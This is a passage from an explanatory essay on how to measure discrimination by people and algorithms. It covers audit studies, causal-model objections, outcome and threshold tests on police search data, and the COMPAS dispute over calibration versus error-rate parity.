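| Whether the patient has cancer | Black patients, by a lot | Black patients are less likely to know their family history |

The three results are consistent because each is the answer to a different question about the same clinic. Someone who reported only the result for identical files would conclude that the problem was discrimination against white patients.

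To measure the systemic part, Bohren and colleagues propose an "iterated audit", which carries the results of an earlier decision into a later one. In a 2023 version of the paper, they started from an older study in which Black applicants for entry-level jobs were less likely to progress than equally qualified white applicants. They wrote three sets of résumés. Set A had white names and the work experience white applicants would have gained at the rates in that study. Set B had Black names and the same experience. Set C had Black names and the smaller amount of experience Black applicants would have gained. According to the trial's registration, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), 208 hiring managers rated résumés drawn from these sets.

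Set C scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than set A. The difference between A and B, which differed only in the name, was small and could have been due to chance. Most of the gap came from the difference in experience between B and C. The researchers had told the managers about the earlier study, which may have made them more careful about names than usual. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lost experience lowers applicants' scores than that direct discrimination is rare. In the journal version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which kept those workers from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

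An estimate of how much discrimination is direct is harder to trust without an experiment. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers lose $2,230 a year in earnings through direct discrimination and $3,740 in total. As with other regressions with controls, the estimated direct effect can include the effects of anything missing from the data.

If a model has no access to group membership, its direct discrimination in this sense is zero and any total discrimination is systemic. People and models may also differ in how easily someone can correct them. In a laboratory experiment, Bohren and colleagues told participants exactly how a performance signal was biased against one group and paid them to predict true performance. The participants who saw the signal corrected for only part of the bias. Others, who saw the first participants' assessments, made no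 statistically significant correction for group. Developers rarely know the size of a bias so precisely, but one who did could subtract it from a model's input, provided the law allowed the model to use group membership.

### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

All these calculations treat sex as separate from experience, department or career plans. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, attacked this assumption in 2018. As Álvarez and Ruggieri summarize the argument, comparing people who differ only in skin color fails to capture how race affects everything else in their lives.

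*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) directs the objection at modularity, the technical assumption that each arrow in a causal model represents a separate mechanism, which a researcher can alter without disturbing the others. The Berkeley diagram has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission. To measure the direct effect of sex on admission, a researcher has to assume that men and women could start choosing departments in the same way while sex continued to affect admission as it does now.

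Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. It would be odd to say that being Catholic causes someone to attend Mass and accept the Pope's authority, or that these things cause someone to be Catholic, because they are part of what being Catholic is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if the whole religion gave up Mass and the papacy, "Catholic" would mean something different and would affect people's lives differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works similarly. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as "a male-y thing", so if nobody did, sex would mean something different too.

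Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and unkind, but this would not be the kind of wrong that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes carry no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and into worse jobs, rejecting them would become discrimination in the usual sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the supposed indirect effects of sex make its direct effect objectionable, and that separating the two has little moral justification. They would prefer diagrams that show which social practices make up a category, followed by a debate about which ways of acting on those practices are unfair.

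The objection is strong against sweeping claims, such as an estimate of how Berkeley would treat women in a world where women and men had the same career plans. The objection is weaker against a claim about one employer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can easily tell a decision maker about a Catholic who skips Mass and see what happens. An audit changes a few thousand CVs but doesn't change the social meaning of race. The earlobe example explains why people should care about the result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

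### Perception, signals and constituents

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) restate the objection as a short argument. Direct racial discrimination requires race to cause worse treatment. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if a researcher can separate its effects from those of the other variables. But race is partly made up of those other variables, so causal models can't represent race as a cause of worse treatment. They also review several earlier replies, not all of which apply to models as they do to human readers.

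James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers should study perceived race. An audit varies what a recruiter believes about an applicant, so nobody has to imagine one person's race changing on its own. This works well for human recruiters, although a name can also change how they interpret the rest of the CV. For example, a recruiter might view a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, differently if the applicant is named Jamal rather than Greg. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the degree. The audit can still show that the recruiter's response depended on perceived race, because perceived race can affect the response by changing how the recruiter interprets the degree.

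A model with a column for race allows, by design, the separation that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt. A tester can change an applicant's value in that column without changing any other input. But the test then measures only the effect of that value, and most of race's influence may have come earlier, through the applicant's history and the records used to train the model. If the model has no such column and no other input that reveals race, the tester has nothing to vary, even under the perception reply.

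Naftali Weinberger suggested in 2022 that audits vary signals of race, such as names, which are influenced by race but are not part of it. Mossé and colleagues object that the name Jamal still means something different on a Black person and on a white person, so the signal is not fully separate from the category. This objection is weaker for a simple scoring model, which gives a postcode the same points whoever lives there. Kilbertus and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction for models between race and its proxies, such as names or languages spoken at home. They show how a developer can cancel a proxy's influence. For example, if living in a certain postcode raises test scores by 3 points, the model can subtract 3 points from the scores of people who live there. Nobody can adjust a recruiter this exactly, but the developer needs a sound estimate of the 3 points.

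In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", such as names, neighborhoods and skin color. They counted treating someone worse because of any of these sticks as racial discrimination. This justifies changing the name in a CV audit, but it could greatly expand what counts as direct discrimination by a model. The scoring model in the previous section had no race input but gave 10 points for living in postcode A. Those points are direct racial discrimination if neighborhood is part of race, but at most indirect if it is only a correlate, and running the model can't show which is right.

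Mossé and colleagues reply by describing race and its constituents at two levels. Suppose a trainer teaches a bird to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. The bird pecked because the object was crimson, and also because it was red. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade, but that is no reason to deny that redness causes pecking. In the same way, race can be a cause even though changing it always changes some of its constituents. The modularity requirement applies within each level and not between them.

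This answers the claim that causal models of race are impossible, but only under the further assumption that every way of changing the shade from red to blue has roughly the same effect on the bird. Likewise, the different ways of changing an applicant's apparent race must have similar effects on the employer. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard" would also change the race a reader is likely to infer, and might have a much larger effect than changing the name. If so, there is no single effect of race to measure. Mossé and colleagues do not claim that the assumption holds.

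This is hard to check with employers, because each variation requires another set of applications. Checking a model takes minutes, and a scoring model can easily fail the check. In the postcode model, moving out of postcode A lowers an applicant's score twice as much as losing a year of experience, and changing the name has no effect. "The effect of race" on that model's scores has no single value until someone specifies which of these changes count.

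Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two questions that the word "cause" can cover. One is whether a person would have received better treatment if her race had been different. The other is whether she would have received better treatment if race itself had been different, for instance if society no longer connected it with certain neighborhoods or schools. An audit addresses the first question, but changing a model's inputs can't answer the second, because a society with different norms would have produced different training data and so perhaps a different learned rule.

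### Choosing the comparator

Courts and researchers usually decide whether someone suffered discrimination by comparing her with somebody from another group. Álvarez and Ruggieri call this comparator *ceteris paribus* if everything else about that person is equal, and *mutatis mutandis* if everything that would have differed with group membership has been adjusted. In their tenure example, the first is the man with as many papers as Clara, and the second is the man with as many as she might have written had she not been a mother. They offer the second comparator as an answer to Kohler-Hausmann. It accepts her point that a protected attribute affects the rest of a person's life, but keeps the causal model she rejects.

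Even "everything else equal" can be interpreted in different ways. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman who was attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. This comparison changes the employee's sex but holds constant the sex of the people he was attracted to. The dissenting judges held his sexual orientation constant instead, comparing him with a woman who was attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

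In-person audits raise the same problem. If the female actor wears a skirt to an interview, should the male actor wear one too? Mossé and colleagues say the answer depends on which people deserve similar treatment. Sending both actors in skirts would be a sensible way to test how an employer treats men who ignore conventions about dress, but a poor way to test how it treats men and women in general.

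In the hiring example, the comparator for a woman with four years of experience is either a man with four years or a man with six. Under the penalty rule, she scores 2 points lower than either of them. Under the experience rule, she scores the same as the man with four years and 2 points lower than the man with six. Under the rule that adds 2 points for women, she scores 2 points higher than the man with four years and the same as the man with six.

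No linear rule that gives any weight to experience can pass both tests. Treating people with equal experience equally requires *d* = 0, and equality with the adjusted comparator requires 2*b* + *d* = 0. Both hold only if *b* = 0, which means ignoring experience. This is true whether a manager or a program applies the rule. If experience matters for the job, the company has to decide whether to leave the women at a disadvantage because of the earlier exclusion or relax its selection standard to offset it, and it can't settle that by measurement.

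As in Clara's case, the adjusted comparison also depends on an estimate of how group membership changed people's lives, which neither the employer nor the model can supply. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that counterfactual fairness requires someone to first choose which alternative worlds to consider. Comparing a model's result on that criterion with a callback gap from a name-change audit means comparing a total effect with a direct effect, so the model could look worse than the employers even if it treated equal CVs more equally than they did.

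## What do success rates show when the decision threshold is hidden, and when it is known?

A researcher can't run a name-change audit on traffic police, because nobody can present an officer with the same driver twice. But police records often list whom officers searched and whether they found anything. Becker's outcome test uses these records to infer how much suspicion officers required before searching drivers of each race, which officers don't write down.

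### From success rates to a hidden threshold

The outcome test assumes that an officer who stops a driver notices things such as the driver's age, criminal record and nervousness, estimates the probability that the driver is carrying drugs or weapons, and searches if the estimate reaches a threshold *t*. Suppose *t* is 30% for white drivers and 10% for Black drivers. Officers will then search some Black drivers on suspicion too weak to make them search a white driver. More of those searches will find nothing, so the success rate, which researchers on policing call the hit rate, will be lower for Black drivers. Researchers using the outcome test reason in reverse, inferring a lower threshold from a lower hit rate. With loans, the warning sign of discrimination against a group is a higher success rate for that group.

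Becker thought the test would work even if the groups differed in average risk. He argued that minority applicants may be less creditworthy on average, but a lender who doesn't discriminate turns away the risky ones, so the minority applicants who get loans should repay as often as white borrowers do (summarized in Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016, *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*).

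The test checks only for a double standard. An officer who correctly treats race as evidence of guilt, and searches everyone above the same probability, has a single threshold and should pass. A name-change audit would count his use of race as direct discrimination, and Simoiu and colleagues note that US law bars officers from using race this way except in narrow circumstances, such as when a suspect's description mentions it. An officer who wrongly believes that Black drivers are more often guilty has a double standard, because he searches them at a lower true probability. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that Becker's own definition covered ignorance as well as hostility.

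### Why the average misleads

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Half the borrowers it approves from group A have a 2% risk and half have an 18% risk, so 10% default. All the borrowers it approves from group B have an 18% risk, so 18% default. The outcome test suggests that the lender was laxer with group B, although it applied the same threshold to both.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard affects people near the threshold, or margin, but the average also includes A's very safe borrowers.

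*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) derives the test from profit maximization. If a lender knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and A's borrowers default less often than B's, the lender could gain by approving more people from A and fewer from B. This doesn't follow for our lender, which knows more about applicants. The next applicant it would approve from A has a risk of at least 20%, whatever the average for A's existing borrowers.

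Infra-marginality can reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues invent two towns with identical police records. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. In the first town, the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so the outcome test correctly indicates that officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second town, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so officers discriminate against blue drivers. The records match because officers in the second town can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones.

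This could easily happen in practice. Innocent minority drivers who expect mistreatment may look as nervous as guilty ones, which would lower the hit rate for searches of their group. The test might then indicate present discrimination when the lower hit rate was an effect of past discrimination.

The same problem arises in medical testing as well as in policing and lending. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) considers why a higher share of Black patients' tests might come back positive. Doctors might have tested Black patients only when they were very likely to be infected. But infection rates were also much higher in Black populations, so the share of positive tests could be higher even if doctors used the same threshold for everyone.

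### The threshold test

In 2001 the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that drivers' behavior would remove the problem. If officers search one kind of driver more, those drivers will carry contraband less often, until all the drivers officers might search are equally likely to be carrying it. No very safe or very risky drivers would then be left to distort the average. Critics replied that this requires every driver to know how likely a search is. Other researchers have directly estimated outcomes in borderline cases, but this works only where cases reach decision makers more or less at random and the researcher can see each decision maker's record.

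Simoiu and colleagues instead estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk together. For each race in each police department, they need to estimate three quantities: the average probability that a stopped driver has contraband, how widely that probability varies between drivers, and the threshold. The records give only two numbers, the search rate and the hit rate, which are too few to determine three unknowns. The researchers therefore assume that the average and the spread each combine a race component, which is the same in every department, and a department component, which is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are then about 600 unknowns and 800 observed rates, so a statistical model can estimate the thresholds that best fit the data.

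They applied this threshold test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Share of stopped drivers searched | Share of searches finding contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers are only 3 percentage points apart, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice that for Black drivers. In 42 of the 100 departments, the simpler tests of search rates and hit rates gave opposite results, with one indicating discrimination against Black drivers and the other against white drivers. The threshold test found a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly every department.

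Raleigh was one of the places where the simpler tests conflicted. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, so the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under its model, the hit rate was higher for Black drivers because more of them were obviously carrying contraband. Some independent evidence supports this. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and across the full dataset such searches succeeded about half the time.

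The reliability of these thresholds depends on the assumptions behind them. Simoiu and colleagues simulated officers whose thresholds varied at random from stop to stop, and the gap between groups persisted. But if Black and white drivers in one city differ in a way that they don't elsewhere, the model may wrongly attribute the difference to the threshold. Goel, who helped to develop the threshold test, and Gaebler object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that running the test takes considerable statistical knowledge.

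### Combining decision rates with success rates

Gaebler and Goel propose a much simpler fix, the "robust outcome test", which counts a result as evidence of discrimination only when decision rates and success rates both indicate it. For loans, this means that a group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. For searches, it means that officers search the group more often and find contraband less often. By this rule, the statewide figures for North Carolina indicate discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but the figures for Asian drivers, and for Black drivers in Raleigh, are inconclusive.

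This combination cannot give a false alarm if the groups' risks have the monotone likelihood ratio property. The property requires that, as the probability of repaying increases, group B's share of the applicants at each level either only rises or only falls.

The proof considers a lender that does not hold B to a higher threshold than A.

- If B's applicants are more reliable overall, the condition guarantees that at least as large a share of them will pass, so B's approval rate won't be lower.
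- If B's applicants are less reliable overall, the condition guarantees that those who pass will repay no more often than A's, so B's repayment rate won't be higher.

Either way, at least one of the two signs of discrimination against B is missing. So when both signs are present, the lender must have held B to a higher threshold, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing which group is more reliable.

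The condition can fail when a decision maker judges one group much more accurately than the other. In a hypothetical example from Gaebler and Goel, a lender uses a 50% threshold for everyone. It approves 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It approves 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The test would wrongly indicate that the lender held the second group to a higher standard. It would also give the opposite of the correct result for the second of the two invented towns.

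Gaebler and Goel estimated risks in four datasets, on loan defaults, reoffending, contraband and law graduates' bar exams, and found that the condition held approximately in all of them. They then simulated decisions using those risks and a range of thresholds. When the combined test was conclusive, it almost always identified the direction of discrimination correctly. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision maker favored.

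Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than they searched Black people.

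Gaebler and Goel take that last result as a sign that the ordinary test is unreliable, because it conflicts with a large body of research on policing. That conflict is a fair reason to suspect the test, but it can't count as new evidence about California. The proof and the simulations are better reasons to prefer the combined test. The main uncertainty is that the California records lacked the detail needed to check the condition, so they had to rely on the fact that it holds approximately in other police data.

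The combined test often misses moderate discrimination when the groups' base rates are far apart. It also shows the direction of a double standard but not its size, so it can't show that one police force discriminates more than another, or more than a model.

A difference in thresholds also doesn't show why the thresholds differ. Simoiu and colleagues worry that officers might search more readily at night, when a larger share of the drivers they stop might be Black. The researchers would not call the resulting gap discrimination. Gaebler and Goel discuss officers who search more readily in minority neighborhoods, and warn that comparing people only within neighborhoods would hide a pattern of discrimination. In both cases, the gap arises because officers use a lower threshold at a particular time or place, and whether it is indirect discrimination depends on whether the police have a good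 reason for doing so.

### Reading the threshold from the model

If a model makes the decision alone, someone has set its threshold, and an auditor with access to the system can look it up. Suppose the lender in the earlier example is a model with accurate risk estimates, and 1,000 people from each group apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 2% risk, approved | 400 | 0 |
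| Applicants with 18% risk, approved | 400 | 500 |
| Applicants with 40% risk, rejected | 200 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 10% | 18% |
| Share of reliable applicants rejected | 14% | 42% |

The model seems too easy on group B judging by the default rates, but too hard on group B judging by the last row, which is the false positive rate when default is the positive case. An auditor who can see that the threshold is 20% for everyone doesn't need to draw either inference. Both gaps arise because group B has more high-risk applicants.

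Corbett-Davies and Goel make this argument for models in general, saying that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. Their main evidence comes from defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police later rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. With a single threshold of 25%, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Equalizing the rates with the least loss in decision quality would require thresholds 14 percentage points apart, with the stricter one for white defendants.

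The model predicts reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants, even though its false positive rates for the two groups differ. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured how well it predicts with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When they deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse, the false positive rates became equal once that group's AUC had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A developer who aimed only for equal false positive rates could therefore reach them by making the model worse.

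In many real systems the threshold is harder to observe. A judge may see a risk score and then decide for herself, so the threshold that matters is hers, and it is as hidden as a police officer's. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports of judges who mentally reduce the scores of female defendants.

Even when the model decides alone, its threshold applies to its estimate of risk, which may be wrong. Gaebler and Goel count a single threshold as a double standard if the estimates are consistently too high for one group. The Florida data contain an example. Among people who scored seven on COMPAS, a commercial measure of the risk of reoffending, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A court that detained everyone who scored seven would therefore be stricter with women,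 although the written rule was the same for both.

Outcomes are still useful for finding this kind of error. Because a model records its scores, its owner can compare people with nearly the same score, which avoids the averaging that makes Becker's test unreliable. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that a bank can usually make this comparison, but an outside researcher, who sees only which loans the bank approved, cannot. Even the bank lacks outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

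### One threshold on a crude score

A model can pass even this comparison and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. It estimates risk from postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, but a larger share of Black applicants live in postcodes with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in minority neighborhoods, which is now illegal in the United States.

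Suppose every applicant has a default risk of either 8% or 40%, which the bank could work out from their credit history. Three-quarters of applicants of either race in the north of the city have the lower risk, compared with half in the south, so the average risk is 16% in the north and 24% in the south. Suppose also that 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live in the north. With a threshold of 20%, a bank that looks only at postcodes approves everyone in the north and no one in the south.

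| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate using postcode only | 80% | 30% |
| Default rate among borrowers using postcode only | 16% | 16% |
| Approval rate using credit history | 70% | 57.5% |
| Default rate among borrowers using credit history | 8% | 8% |

The postcode model has one threshold, its scores are calibrated across groups, and the borrowers it approves default equally often whatever their race. Yet among applicants whose true risk is 8%, it approves 86% of white people and 39% of Black people. The bank also loses money by using this model. If equal numbers of Black and white people apply, using credit history would let the bank make more loans and halve its default rate.

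So an auditor can't clear a model only because its code has one threshold. The outcome test would also miss the problem in this example, because the default rates are equal. The large gap in approval rates is a reason to investigate, though a smaller gap remains even when the bank uses all its information. To identify the problem, an auditor has to check what information the model leaves out.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives this approach some mathematical support. It measures how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on true risk, and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less. The recommendation can conflict with rules against using protected attributes, because the most accurate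 estimate may depend on sex, as it did in Florida. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016.

The effect of leaving out information is easier to investigate in a model than in a loan officer. It is hard to establish which parts of a file a loan officer ignored, but an auditor can add credit history to the postcode model, retrain it and count how many applicants move across the threshold. The auditor needs the applicants' credit histories to do this, and the bank may never have collected them.

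### Gaps that began before the decision

*Testing discrimination in practice*, a second reply to Corbett-Davies and Goel, concedes that unequal success rates are a poor guide to the threshold but suggests that infra-marginality can be an advantage. Testing only people at the margin means taking everyone's risk as given. A gap in average success rates may lead someone to ask why one group has so many people far from the threshold, and so to find unfairness that began before the decision.

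In the lending example, nobody in group B has an estimated risk of 2%. One possible explanation is that employers discriminated against B's members, who now have less secure incomes and really do default more often. Another is that earlier lenders refused to deal with them, so they have no credit records. The 18% could then be an average across reliable people with a 2% risk and unreliable people with a 34% risk, whom the model can't tell apart. The default rates are the same under both explanations, but the remedies differ. Collecting data on rent payments might let the model recognize B's reliable borrowers under the second explanation, but would change little under the first.

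The second explanation also weakens the argument from known thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that B's high average doesn't reveal a double standard. But B's different risk distribution may reflect the lender's information as well as B itself, because the spread of estimated risks depends on the data available for estimating them.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped to cause the differences in rearrest rates, but they think it is misleading to call a model unfair for estimating present risks accurately, and they doubt that changing its scores would help. They also show that error rates can improve when a group's treatment before the decision gets worse. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting Black people for minor drug offenses.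 This brings in another 500 defendants who pose no danger, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 20%, although the court treats nobody better. A gap between groups can be a good reason to investigate what happened before the decision, but its size doesn't reliably measure what went wrong.

Kasy questions whether a single standard is fair. He imagines a company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to profits. It passes over Lakisha because it predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because he will probably look after elderly relatives. If the predictions are accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone, there is no double standard. Kasy concludes that such definitions of fairness reflect the employer's interests. He would judge the algorithm by its effects on people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse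 off.

An expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), also puts more emphasis on consequences. It contrasts diabetes screening, where there are enough tests for everyone and people broadly agree on what a good policy would achieve, with college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. A single threshold on predicted risk suits diabetes screening better than admissions. Kasy's objection would apply equally to a manager who promoted people by the same standard, so it is no reason to judge the algorithm differently.

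## Should people and algorithms meet the same statistical standard?

The best-known dispute about fairness in algorithms concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and do not use race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests, which are a flawed record of crime. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that police would arrest the defendant again within two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*).

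| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value of a high score | 63% | 59% |

The base rates come from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and the predictive values follow from the other three rows.

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had high scores, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS (then called Northpointe), objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the difference in base rates. It preferred to compare predictive values, which were similar. COMPAS was also roughly calibrated across groups, so a given score meant about the same chance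 of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

The gap in error rates remained when researchers changed parts of ProPublica's method. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it barely changed the error rates. Some critics thought a score of 5 was too low a cutoff, but Chouldechova found a large gap at a higher cutoff too.

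### Why the measures conflict

Both sides' figures can be correct because the false positive rate (FPR) and the predictive value (PPV) relate the same mistakes to different totals.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who have the predicted property is *pN*, and the predictor correctly picks out *pN*(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct pick there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the property gives Chouldechova's formula:

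FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only useful exception is a predictor that makes no false positives. In Broward County, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, was about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal predictive values and false negative rates, this difference would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

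Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated in each group, it cannot also have the same average among reoffenders in both groups and the same average among non-reoffenders in both groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of those exceptions is close to true.

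All of this applies whether a person or a program makes the predictions. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on AI failures, describes an experiment in which human assessors predicted reoffending and showed the same racial disparity in their errors. Telling them each defendant's race made no difference. A judge who never used COMPAS would face the same conflict, although nobody could measure it without a record of the judge's predictions.

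### A hiring committee that would pass an audit

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses a hiring committee to ask whether people already accept, in human decisions, the kind of disparity that the makers of COMPAS regard as unfair. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination kept most of the women from getting the required experience, so only 20 women are qualified, compared with 180 men. The committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women. Changing an applicant's sex would never change the committee's decision, so a name-change audit would find no bias.

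| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 84% (162 of 194) | 27% (18 of 66) |

The formula holds for both groups. For men, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 180/320 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 32/162, so the false positive rate is 0.5625 × 0.1975 × 0.9, or 10%. For women, the calculation is 0.0417 × 2.667 × 0.9, which is also 10%. The committee makes mistakes at the same rate about both sexes, but the men it approves are much more likely to be qualified than the women it approves.

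Becker's outcome test would give a different result from the audit. If the employer hired everyone the committee accepted, 73% of the women would turn out to be unqualified, compared with 16% of the men. The test would therefore indicate that the committee had held women to a lower standard. This is correct under Gaebler and Goel's definition, because the committee accepted women who were less likely to be qualified than the men it accepted.

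Lippert-Rasmussen sees no unfair bias against the men here, and expects many people to agree. The committee could match the men's predictive value while still accepting 18 qualified women only if it accepted three or four of the 480 unqualified women instead of 48. It can't distinguish qualified from unqualified women that well, so it would have to demand more of women than of men, which is direct discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points for being a man. He finds it hard to accept that men could still complain of bias against them, as they could if fairness requires calibration, as long as the committee's approval remained better evidence of being qualified for men than for women.

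### Three claims that conflict

The example leads Lippert-Rasmussen to three claims, each of which he finds plausible:

- A lack of calibration does not make hiring unfairly biased.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in whether a lack of calibration is unfair.
- A lack of calibration makes sentencing unfairly biased.

At most two of these three claims can be true. (The committee only says yes or no, so it is calibrated if each verdict is right equally often for both sexes.) Someone who thinks the hiring committee is fair and also defends COMPAS because it is calibrated must therefore find a relevant difference between hiring and sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen considers four possible differences and rejects them all.

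One possible difference is that COMPAS is an algorithm and the committee is not. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who fills one job using the committee and another using software. The same people apply for both jobs, and the software reaches the same verdict as the committee on every applicant. He finds it incredible that some applicants could complain of unfair bias in one case but not the other.

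Another difference is that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit. But staying out of prison is also a benefit, and learning that the job was miserable would not change anyone's view of whether the selection was fair.

Job applicants offer evidence about themselves, while courts take theirs from official records, and this difference might also matter. To test this, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an employer who assesses applicants using statistics about groups they belong to, and defendants who volunteer for a COMPAS assessment based on individual information. He doubts that these changes would alter anyone's view about calibration in either setting.

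The last difference is that courts are part of the state, which may share the blame for unequal base rates, while a private company may bear none. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people who care about calibration would still care if the difference in reoffending came entirely from injustice in another country. He also thinks it wouldn't matter whether the employer was private or public.

His replies about evidence and the state rest partly on guesses about how people would react, and he admits that the overall argument is inconclusive. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the cases differ. The reply about software is more convincing, because the two decisions it compares differ only in what made them.

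The intuitions may also conflict because people favor whichever measure helps the group that has suffered injustice. In the hiring case, calibration would hurt women, whom employers had already treated unjustly. In the COMPAS case, equal false positive rates would help Black defendants, who are also a disadvantaged group. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions a version of this view, that a procedure is objectionable if it compounds an earlier injustice, but doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. If the view is correct, neither measure is a general standard of fairness for people or for algorithms.

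### Would anyone prefer to be in the other group?

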